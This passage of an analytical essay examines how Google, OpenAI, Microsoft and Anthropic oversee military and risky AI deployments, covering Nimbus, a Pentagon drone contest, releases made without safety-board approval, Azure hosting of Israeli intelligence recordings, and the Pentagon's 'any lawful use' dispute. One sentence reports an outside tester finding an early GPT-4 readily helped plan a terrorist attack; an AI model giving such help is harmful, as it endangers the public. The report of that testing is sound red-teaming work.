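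However, the old pledges were less clear than they looked. The weapons pledge covered technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, so a general-purpose cloud service could comply even if an army used it. The surveillance pledge depended on international norms, and Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) shows that reviewers were still testing a framework for interpreting those norms four years later. Google signed the Nimbus contract while all the pledges were in force. Staff lost a good argument when Google removed the pledges, but it is harder to say how many contracts the pledges had prevented.

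A few months after the change, Alphabet, Google's parent company, faced a shareholder proposal for an independent audit of Google's procedures for checking whether customers in conflict zones used its products to harm human rights. The board recommended voting against the proposal and, according to The Intercept, cited the AI Principles as one reason no further oversight was necessary.

### The drone-swarm contest

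Early in 2026 Google entered a Pentagon contest for software that would let a commander direct a swarm of autonomous drones by voice. The contest offered $100 million in prizes and was to run in stages over six months. Entrants had to turn spoken orders into digital instructions. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* quotes a sample order for the drones to hold position and save their batteries unless a threat crossed a certain line. Later stages covered "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", which sound much closer to weapons work than renting out servers does.

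The Pentagon selected Google's proposal, along with those of OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, but not Anthropic's. On 11 February, a few weeks after submitting the proposal, Google told the government that it was withdrawing. The public learned of both the entry and the withdrawal on 28 April, almost eleven weeks later, from Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

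Google officially blamed its withdrawal on a lack of "resourcing", but internal records showed that the decision had followed an ethics review. A spokesperson said that the company wanted to focus on projects "where our models are most effective", and did not address questions about the review. The review is the more likely explanation, because a company usually knows how many engineers it can spare before it submits a bid. But the order of events doesn't prove that the review caused the withdrawal, and Google may have been short of people. If the review was the cause, it stopped a project that the written principles no longer banned outright.

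Several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed, according to *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, UAS Vision's reprint of the Bloomberg story. The recorded objections came from people who wanted to continue, unlike the best-known objections to Maven, which came from people who wanted Google to stop. It is unclear how many others at Google knew the company had entered the contest.

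On 27 April hundreds of employees sent Pichai a letter opposing classified military work, and the next day Google confirmed an agreement to supply its Gemini models for it. If they had known about Google's withdrawal from the drone project, they could have cited it as a precedent, or asked why Google would decline one project and accept the other. The Next Web suggests that Google was willing to sell general-purpose AI to the military but not to build a particular weapon. Google did not explain the drone review, so staff could only guess whether its reviewers had made that distinction.

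Google also lost little by withdrawing. It had submitted a bid but had not committed to building anything, so it gave up only a few weeks' work and a chance at the prize money. With Nimbus, Google knew the main risks before it bid, when withdrawing would have lost it only future business. Reviewers gave their advice early enough in both cases, and the outcomes differed because executives responded to it differently.

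### What a confidential review can do

Confidentiality lets a company drop a bid without embarrassing the customer, and reviewers can be franker when they don't expect their words to be published. International lawyers told The Intercept that Google could face greater legal liability because it had acknowledged the risks of Nimbus in writing. A company that expected every such assessment to leak might ask its reviewers to write less down, and executives would then decide with less information.

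But a confidential review can cover only the facts that reviewers receive. Dragonfly's engineers did not tell the privacy team about the data from 265.com, and few people outside the project knew enough to do so. A confidential review also does little to restrain the executives who have the final say, because staff who have not read a warning cannot ask why the executives rejected it.

It also can't do much to earn the trust of staff. In October 2026 Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI Principles and gives employees channels for raising concerns. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports this alongside criticism from Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who had resigned that month. He said the company's oversight of military and classified work was not meaningful or sufficient. Most employees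 could not judge who was right, because they could not see which contracts the reviewers had refused. The channels for raising concerns are also of little use to employees who don't know that a contract exists.

Google has sometimes disclosed refusals without naming a customer. In 2021 it said that its cloud division had turned down many proposals for custom AI to assess people's creditworthiness, and had then paused all such work because of the risk of discrimination. Google could have used a similar notice in February 2026 to tell staff that it had left a military contest after an ethics review. But staff would need to hear about a contract still under negotiation before the reviewers had finished, and Google's published procedures did not provide for that.

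## The Deployment Safety Board of OpenAI and Microsoft, 2022 to 2023

Google's ethics reviewers mostly saw the deals they had to judge, but executives could overrule them. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reviewers sometimes did not hear of a release until after it had happened. OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before the public used them. According to former staff and directors, each company released something in 2022 or 2023 without the board's approval. OpenAI's directors, who could dismiss the chief executive, often knew less about releases than the staff did.

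Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board of directors in 2018, filed in 2024 against the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, its president, Greg Brockman, and Microsoft. Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) quotes the claim that they "stole a charity". The trial opened in a federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz covered some of the same events in a New Yorker investigation published that month, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

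Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and his lawyers used the testimony to attack Altman's honesty. Two of the witnesses, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were former directors who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. But they testified under oath, and Toner had made some of the same allegations in public two years earlier.

### Which releases needed approval

OpenAI and Microsoft created the safety board to review potentially risky models before releasing them to users, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. The trial coverage does not say who appointed its members. OpenAI had stated that the board would approve decisions to deploy models "above a certain capability threshold", without giving the threshold. In August 2024, two years after the India test, Senator Warren's office (2024) wrote to Altman to ask what the threshold was. The letter also requested a flowchart of the review process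 showing who could veto a release and when somebody else could overrule them, which the senator's staff could not work out from public information.

A threshold also requires somebody to decide, before any review, whether a release crosses it. OpenAI's wording didn't specify whether a small test by a partner counted as deployment, whether a new feature needed its own approval, or whether a cheaper version of an existing model was a new model. The disputes described below were about cases like these.

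The safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which ran the nonprofit that controlled the company. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who became a director in 2018, testified that this structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. But Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that it worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the directors informed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority, but whoever decided what to tell them had much of the real authority.

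### The India test

In 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, which had not been released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, heard that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He made this public in June 2024 in a New York Times story, which the NZ Herald reprinted. By his account, the safety board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

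McCauley found out by chance. The New Yorker reported that an employee told her about the test informally after a directors' meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored", according to Madhyamam Online's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

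Altman can only have concealed the test from the directors if he knew about it, and the evidence on whether he did is unclear. Madhyamam Online reports that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, but also that nobody disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from junior staff, or if leaders had heard of the plan but didn't know that Microsoft had gone ahead. In either case, the employee who spoke to McCauley knew more about the test than Altman did. If Altman did know, his silence looks more like strategic silence.

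Microsoft at first denied the story. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, which made Kokotajlo's warning easy to discount until the company changed its account. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed, since Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was one that Microsoft disputed. Microsoft then reversed its position. Madhyamam Online dates the admission to 2026, but Senator Warren's office had already described it in August 2024. Kokotajlo had the story second-hand, yet he was right about the model and Shaw was wrong. Shaw may have been passing on a mistaken answer from colleagues, which is easy to imagine in a company as large as Microsoft.

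Shaw also said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" reviewed and approved it. This suggests that the companies were still working out their arrangements during the India test, and that the rule Microsoft broke may have been less settled than the board's formal name implies.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, conceded at the trial that the India test had posed no large risk. That is a substantial point in Microsoft's favour. A limited test is a sensible way to find faults in a product, and this one did reveal strange behaviour before the wider release. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, was stricter about a later case. He testified that directors could not accept a chief executive releasing a model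 without review and falsely saying that it needed none, even if the model proved safe. The two positions are compatible, because the India test may have been harmless even though the people responsible for judging that had no chance to do so beforehand.

Kokotajlo's claim about what happened next is more worrying. If the safety board learned of the test before Bing's wider release, it knew in time to delay that release. As with Google's chatbot Bard, early knowledge did not lead to a delay. Shaw's statement offers a more favourable explanation, that reviewers examined the wider release and were satisfied with it.

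### Toner asks for proof

Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University, joined the board of directors in 2021. According to the New Yorker investigation, she asked for proof that the safety board had approved certain features of GPT-4 and found that it had not approved some of them.

Toner's check was simple, because an approval should leave a document that any director can ask to see. Directors who rely on executives' summaries learn only what the executives believe or choose to tell them. But Toner could ask for the paperwork only because she knew the features existed. The same request would not have uncovered the India test, because no one had told the directors about it.

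Directors could also lack first-hand knowledge of the models. An outside tester found that an early GPT-4 would readily help plan a terrorist attack, and that a later "safety" version was almost the same. The tester urged one of OpenAI's directors to try the model and form their own opinion.

### The exemption that the lawyers had not given

The clearest evidence about the safety board concerns a conversation between Sam Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Murati testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. She said this was false, as Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*. Murati had checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that his account did not match Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former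 OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). She then sent the model to the board.

Murati could do this because she was senior enough to call the company's top lawyer and send a model for review on her own initiative. An engineer who heard from the chief executive that the lawyers had cleared a release would probably have kept working.

Her testimony is better evidence that the two men's accounts differed than of why they differed. Altman might have misunderstood Kwon or remembered a conversation about a different model. Murati did not think so, and by the time of the trial she was running another AI company. But she had worked closely with both men, and the dismissal later showed that she was not simply Altman's opponent.

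Other witnesses described a similar dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Toner testified that OpenAI released it without the safety board's review and that Altman told the directors it needed none. McCauley accused Altman of misleading others on the same question, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. Murati sent the model she described for review, so if that model was GPT-4 Turbo, her account conflicts with Toner's. Murati may have been describing another model, or OpenAI may have launched before the review was complete. Toner may also have relied on what Altman had told the directors and not known what Murati did afterwards.

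A chief executive could reasonably and openly argue that a cheaper version of a reviewed model doesn't need a second full review, and the safety board could agree to a short check. Murati complained that Altman had attributed the decision to lawyers who had not made it. If she had believed him, that would have ended the discussion.

### How the directors learned of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a 2024 podcast quoted in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. Toner repeated the account under oath in 2026, saying she had seen screenshots on Twitter. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge's trial coverage that she was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things".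 She had concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role."

Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, supported her. Zilis testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about a launch of that size happening without any communication with them. It was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. Zilis has four children with Musk, and Musk's lawyers represented her at the trial. But she also considered Altman a friend, voted for the 2023 Microsoft contract that Musk was attacking, and sent Altman a message of support after his dismissal.

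The staff who built ChatGPT and prepared its launch knew about it before the directors did. The directors learned of it at the announcement stage of the seven-stage sequence, when most of Google's staff would normally expect to learn of a contract. The directors had the right to remove the person who approved the launch, but they had no chance to question the decision beforehand.

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and its leaders may have thought it too minor to need the directors' attention. Toner said the directors were worried less about ChatGPT's safety than about what they could infer about Altman from not being told. That excuse is also weaker for GPT-4 Turbo, which came a year later, when Altman knew how the directors had felt about ChatGPT.

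### The dismissal

In the autumn of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, approached Toner with serious concerns about Altman. On 17 November the directors dismissed Altman, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner testified that they dismissed him for a pattern of behaviour, including resistance to oversight, rather than for any one action. Employees threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back as chief executive the following Tuesday. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

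During those five days the directors knew things that most of the staff did not. Their statement mentioned neither the safety board nor the India test, so employees had little information when deciding whether to sign a petition for Altman's return. The directors, who had complained for years about not being informed, were asking several hundred people to accept their decision without the evidence. Murati, who wanted Altman back, testified that the directors had not followed "a process that could be trusted" and had not been open about the dismissal.

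It is hard to say whether more openness would have saved the directors. Murati knew about the disputed legal advice and still wanted Altman to return. Campbell said she had supported his return because she understood it to be the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart, which would probably have benefited Microsoft. For people in that position, what would happen without Altman mattered more than his record with reviewers. The threat by staff to leave was more powerful here than it had been at Google over Maven, but they used it to bring back the chief executive whom the directors had found too hard to oversee.

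### The replies and the verdict

In his testimony, Altman rejected Musk's claims and said that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money. He also said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified that the company was deeply committed to safety, as Piedmont Exedra reported. Although Musk's lawyers had called her, Campbell said that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's. These replies deal with Altman's character and OpenAI's general conduct, but don't explain why Altman's account of the legal advice differed from Kwon's.

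KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury found for Altman and OpenAI in May 2026 and that Musk said he would appeal. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Musk had asked for tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. The case concerned what the defendants owed to Musk and the charity, so the verdict did not establish whether Altman had misled Murati or whether GPT-4 Turbo went through review.

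### Who tells the reviewers

A review board usually relies on people outside the board to tell it about a release. Microsoft was responsible for doing so in India, and OpenAI's executives were responsible for the model in Murati's testimony, though one of them had just said that no review was necessary. In both cases, the people responsible for notifying the board also wanted to release the product, and notifying the board could only delay the release.

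Better testing does not help with releases the board never hears about. Suppose, with invented figures, that a board finds 90% of the serious faults in the releases it examines but hears of only 70% of releases. If faults are equally common in the rest, it finds 63% of them overall. Better tests that catch 99% would raise the total to about 69%, while hearing of every release would raise it to 90% with the old tests. The real total could be lower if the unreviewed releases have more faults, since executives have the most reason to skip a review when they expect it to cause a delay. Toner testified that the safety board's procedures became "less slapdash" over time, but this helped only with the models that reached it. At the time of her deposition she still worried about its "fragility".

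Staff are a second source of information, since some of them will nearly always know that a release is coming. Employees at OpenAI knew or suspected that the India test had skipped approval, but a director learned of it only through an informal conversation. Kokotajlo took his wider concerns to Altman in 2023 and urged the company to "pivot to safety". He said Altman agreed but little changed. He resigned in April 2024, refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI then gave to departing staff, and went to the press two months later. By then GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a year. Senator Warren's office observed that OpenAI's employees seemed to have raised safety concerns publicly only after a product's release.

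OpenAI introduced an anonymous "Integrity Line" for such concerns in March 2024 and has since published its own safety framework. Warren's office asked how many reports the line had received and how many had reached the directors. The second number matters more for oversight, because if a report goes no further than the executives responsible for the release, the directors are no better informed than they were about India.

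## Microsoft and Israeli military use of Azure, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's safety board did not know about the India test because Microsoft had not told it, and Microsoft's headquarters later had a similar problem with its Israeli subsidiary. From 2022 an Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. When journalists reported this in August 2025, Microsoft said it had not known. By then some of its employees had been protesting against its work for the Israeli military for more than a year.

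### The protests and the first review

No Azure for Apartheid, a group founded by Microsoft employees in 2024, wants the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military. In October 2024, Microsoft fired two of the group's organisers after they held a lunchtime vigil at headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza, according to a campaign page, Action Network's *Microsoft*. The company fired two more employees after they protested at its 50th-anniversary event in April 2025. eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?* reported that those two had emailed thousands of colleagues about the contracts.

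On 15 May 2025 Microsoft announced that it had reviewed the matter with help from an outside firm, interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents. Microsoft (2025) had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. Hossam Nasr, one of the fired organisers, complained that the reviewers had never engaged with No Azure for Apartheid. A few hours before the announcement, the group had sent Microsoft a letter signed by 1,515 employees. They were fewer than 1% of the company's staff, a much smaller share than had signed Google's Maven petition.

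With the review, Microsoft publicly acknowledged for the first time that it was supplying the Israeli military with advanced AI during the war, according to an Associated Press report cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Microsoft also disclosed that it had given Israel emergency help to rescue hostages in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and had refused some of the requests. Employees learned this 19 months after the attack, when they could no longer influence those decisions.

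### The stored phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won support for a separate, customised area within Azure. By early 2022 engineers from Microsoft and Unit 8200 were in daily contact.

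By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

Microsoft replied that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, that the project was not secret, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, summarising the Guardian, reported that engineers had been told not to mention the unit by name. If so, a colleague on another team could have heard about the project without knowing who the customer was.

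Nine days after the investigation appeared, Microsoft opened a second review, overseen by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The rest of Microsoft's business with the ministry continued.

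Microsoft could reverse this deployment fairly easily because it had sold to the ministry on its standard terms, which ban mass surveillance of civilians. According to a Guardian report that GeekWire summarised, Microsoft had bid for Project Nimbus and lost because it would not accept all of Israel's demands. Losing that contract left Microsoft freer to act than Google. The customer also had an alternative, as sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

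### What headquarters could not see

In May 2025 Microsoft had acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what Israel's defence ministry did on clouds run by other companies. These limits were real, but they don't explain why the first review missed Unit 8200, whose recordings were reportedly in Microsoft's own data centres. The obstacle there was Microsoft's promise to customers that it will not read their files in this kind of investigation. Few banks or hospitals would rent its servers without that promise.

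The promise is only a partial explanation, because Covington's investigators kept to it in the second review and read no customer data. They found enough to justify cutting off services in Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Some of these records must have existed during the first review. The second team knew where to look because it had what Microsoft called "additional and precise allegations". But Microsoft could have asked sooner, without opening any customer files, why an eavesdropping agency needed so much storage.

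The employees best placed to answer the reviewers' questions worked in Israel. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at the subsidiary were "not supposed to be told exactly what it is", but the unit had told Microsoft that it was running out of server space and that the files were audio. Globes' *Microsoft president* reported that, after the August investigation, senior people at Microsoft suspected some Israeli employees of having concealed what they knew when the first reviewers questioned them. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis by the human rights institute IHRB, concluded that the first review found nothing wrong partly because the best-informed employees had said the least. Microsoft has not published a finding that anyone misled the reviewers.

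### How a clearance can silence an employee

Security clearances could explain some of that silence without anyone having been dishonest. A government grants a clearance to an individual, who is then legally required to keep its secrets from uncleared colleagues, however senior they are.

Suppose an engineer in Tel Aviv has an Israeli clearance and knows what a military customer keeps on Azure. An investigator from headquarters near Seattle asks about it but has no Israeli clearance, so a full answer could be a crime. If the engineer declines to answer, the investigator at least learns that there is something to find. But the engineer can also answer truthfully about licences and invoices and leave out the rest, and the investigator may accept that as a complete answer. Google had expected a similar barrier between its executives and the cleared Israeli team it planned for Project Nimbus.

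This leaves headquarters, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, able to cancel the contract but dependent on the subsidiary to learn whether it should. Personal ties may make this worse. Some Microsoft engineers on the project had served in Unit 8200, and The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the inquiry looked at whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties. No published evidence shows that a clearance stopped a particular employee from answering the first reviewers, but Microsoft later promised to improve how it manages clearances, among other things.

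In the spring of 2026 Microsoft sent a team to Israel to examine how reliably its subsidiary there reported to headquarters. The subsidiary's general manager, Alon Haimovich, then left after four years in the job, and several managers in its governance department also left. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* linked his departure to a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. It also reported that Microsoft France would run the subsidiary temporarily, which company sources denied to Ynet. Microsoft announced only that Haimovich was stepping down, and praised the subsidiary's growth. The National (2026) reported that No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of trying to hide its actions.

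### The new reporting channel

On 5 November 2025 Smith told all employees about Trusted Technology Review, a new section of the company's Integrity Portal, the website where they already reported misconduct and security problems. Any employee can use the new section to report a practice that may break Microsoft's policies on developing or deploying technology. Employees may report anonymously, and the company's standard policy against retaliation applies. In June 2026 Microsoft wrote in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that a Trusted Technology group follows up the reports and sends them to other teams "where appropriate". Neither Smith's announcement nor the summary gives a deadline or says that the employee will get an answer.

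The channel carries information from staff to managers. Microsoft did not commit to telling engineers about draft contracts, so most reports will probably concern deployments that have already begun, although an engineer who happened to hear of a draft could use the channel before the contract was signed. An employee must also suspect a breach of policy, so the channel does not cover objections to a contract that an employee thinks is wrong but that complies with every rule.

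Anonymity gives less protection on a small project, where managers can guess who wrote a detailed report. The channel may also not work for the employees who know most about military customers, because someone with a security clearance who entered classified information into the portal could break the same law as someone who told a manager. The policy against retaliation covers reports, so it would do little to protect someone fired for a sit-in.

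Microsoft's June summary gives no figure for the reports received, and no example of a deployment that changed because of one. The company publishes more about its reviewers. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses" of AI between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly 30% of them for systems built for particular customers. Those figures don't show how often the reviewers refused a use. Employees do use internal routes of some kind. According to a shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice group, staff have filed ethics reports about the use of Microsoft's cloud by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Microsoft said it did not believe the agency was using its cloud for mass surveillance.

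### Reviews before and after signature

In his November message, Smith also promised to strengthen the review Microsoft conducts before signing contracts that carry particular human rights risks. By June 2026 the company was changing that process for national security customers. Of Microsoft's promises, this one most clearly applies before the company commits to a contract. But the information goes to reviewers, and it is unclear from the summary who they are, whether they can block a contract, or whether the engineers who would do the work hear about it.

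A better review in 2021 might have helped. According to the leaked documents, Unit 8200 told Microsoft that it planned to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including top secret material. The documents summarising Sariel's meeting with Nadella did not mention Palestinians. In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that European human rights laws could lead to orders restricting the service. A reviewer who had read the meeting notes and knew what Unit 8200 does could have raised the same risk before the engineers started work.

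Reviewing a contract once would not have been enough, though, because the customer's use of Azure changed. By March 2024 the Israeli military was using Azure's AI tools 64 times as much as in September 2023, according to leaked figures cited in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*. Microsoft now plans to review periodically how its policies apply when a project grows or events intervene. These reviews would happen after a contract is signed, but they could still inform a decision on renewal.

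Microsoft promised to examine how it manages clearances "in certain countries" and to give employees clearer guidance. This might help headquarters learn more from its subsidiaries, but it doesn't involve telling other staff anything. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft’s Summary-of-Findings Report* (2026) called the promise vague, a criticism with some merit. The summary doesn't include a more concrete rule, such as requiring cleared employees to tell headquarters whenever they cannot answer a question, without revealing the answer. Headquarters could then insist on a reviewer with the right clearance or turn down the work.

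### The critics and Microsoft's reply

Human Rights Watch (2025) called the September cut-off "an important first step" and asked Microsoft to review all its business with the Israeli authorities. In May 2026, Access Now, Amnesty International and three other groups wrote that current and former employees had repeatedly warned the company's leaders and had often faced reprisals. The groups asked for the inquiry's full findings. Microsoft published its five-page summary on 4 June. Investor Advocates for Social Justice called it "wholly inadequate" and objected that journalists had found the misuse before Microsoft's own checks did.

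In August 2025 Microsoft promised to make the factual findings public. Microsoft can argue that the summary did so, since the summary confirmed the September findings and said that Covington's later work had not changed them. A coalition of legal groups disagreed in Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services Likely Contributing Substantially* (2026), and in December was still asking for a complete report. Employees would have learned more from a complete report. The summary does not explain why the first review failed, so it gives employees little basis for judging whether the next one will do better.

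Microsoft's board opposed a shareholder proposal for a report on how well the company's human rights checks work. It defended the checks as "longstanding", "robust" and in line with United Nations principles, The National (2025) reported. The proposal won 26.34% of the vote in December 2025, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, and investors filed it again in 2026.

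Some evidence still reaches the public by other routes. Whistleblowers told human rights groups that Microsoft hosts data from Al Munasseq, an app through which Palestinians apply for Israeli permits to work, travel or get medical care. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reported that on 7 December 2026 two groups asked the Dutch data protection regulator to investigate. Microsoft said it took the allegations seriously and would answer any questions from regulators. The Israeli agency that runs the app called it "entirely voluntary". It is not publicly known whether the whistleblowers worked for Microsoft or had tried Trusted Technology Review first.

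### Staff pressure and press reports

TRT World's *Microsoft’s Israel scandal raises questions over Big Tech accountability* described the cut-off as a direct concession to No Azure for Apartheid. IHRB attributed it to journalism and the legal review that followed, not to staff criticism. The timing supports IHRB's account. Months of petitions, emails and disrupted speeches preceded the May review, which left the contracts unchanged and was itself a response to concerns about press stories. The August press investigation led Microsoft to open a new inquiry within nine days and make the cut-off within seven weeks. Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company "could not access".

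Smith's thanks are not conclusive, because it would have been awkward for him to credit people who had just occupied his office. Protesters also set up an encampment at headquarters that August. The company had already announced its investigation, so these protests were at most a small part of the reason for it, but they may have made leaders more reluctant to close it quietly. European law gave leaders another reason for reluctance, because the servers were in the Netherlands and Ireland.

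Staff also contributed to the press reports. Some of the 11 sources worked at Microsoft, and somebody leaked its documents. Microsoft's leaders responded to specific evidence of a breach of their own terms, which a few insiders had but the petitioners did not. The campaign's influence is easier to see in Trusted Technology Review, since a company worried only about journalists would have had less reason to build a channel for employees. Investors mattered there too. Microsoft filed Smith's message with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on the day he sent it, as material relevant to a proposal at the coming shareholders' meeting, in its *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025).

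Organisers were still demanding in August 2026 that Microsoft cut all ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, had reported in May that the defence ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of the year, probably on a smaller scale. Employees who read that report had more than seven months' notice of the decision.

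## Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon, February and March 2026

In February 2026, staff at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could read in the news about military contract terms that their companies had not yet accepted. Microsoft's staff, by contrast, learned from journalists what a customer had been doing with a service the company had sold it years earlier. The Pentagon wanted to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that night, about a day after its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to staff about the talks.

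### The demand for "any lawful use"

"Any lawful use" terms let a government customer use a model for any purpose the law permits and prevent the supplier from adding limits of its own. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to accept such terms as part of a plan to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Hegseth's order was public, so staff at any AI company could have known that new military contracts for AI would have to include the clause.

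Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon decides to strike without direct human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. Amodei argued that existing law did not cover the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons when a mistake could be so grave.

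The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic banned, but it objected to a private company setting the limits. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said it was unclear which uses the two bans covered, and that the military could not negotiate over each use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 pm that Friday to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The district court later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei said on Thursday that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept.

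### The designation and the court cases

The statute Hegseth cited in his letter to Anthropic defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk on Friday and told every military contractor to stop all business with the company, even work that had nothing to do with the military. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

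The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, holding that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had not followed the statute. Michael's emails helped Anthropic's case. On 2 March he called the company an unacceptable threat in a memo, but two days later he sent Amodei revised contract language with the comment "we are very close here". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

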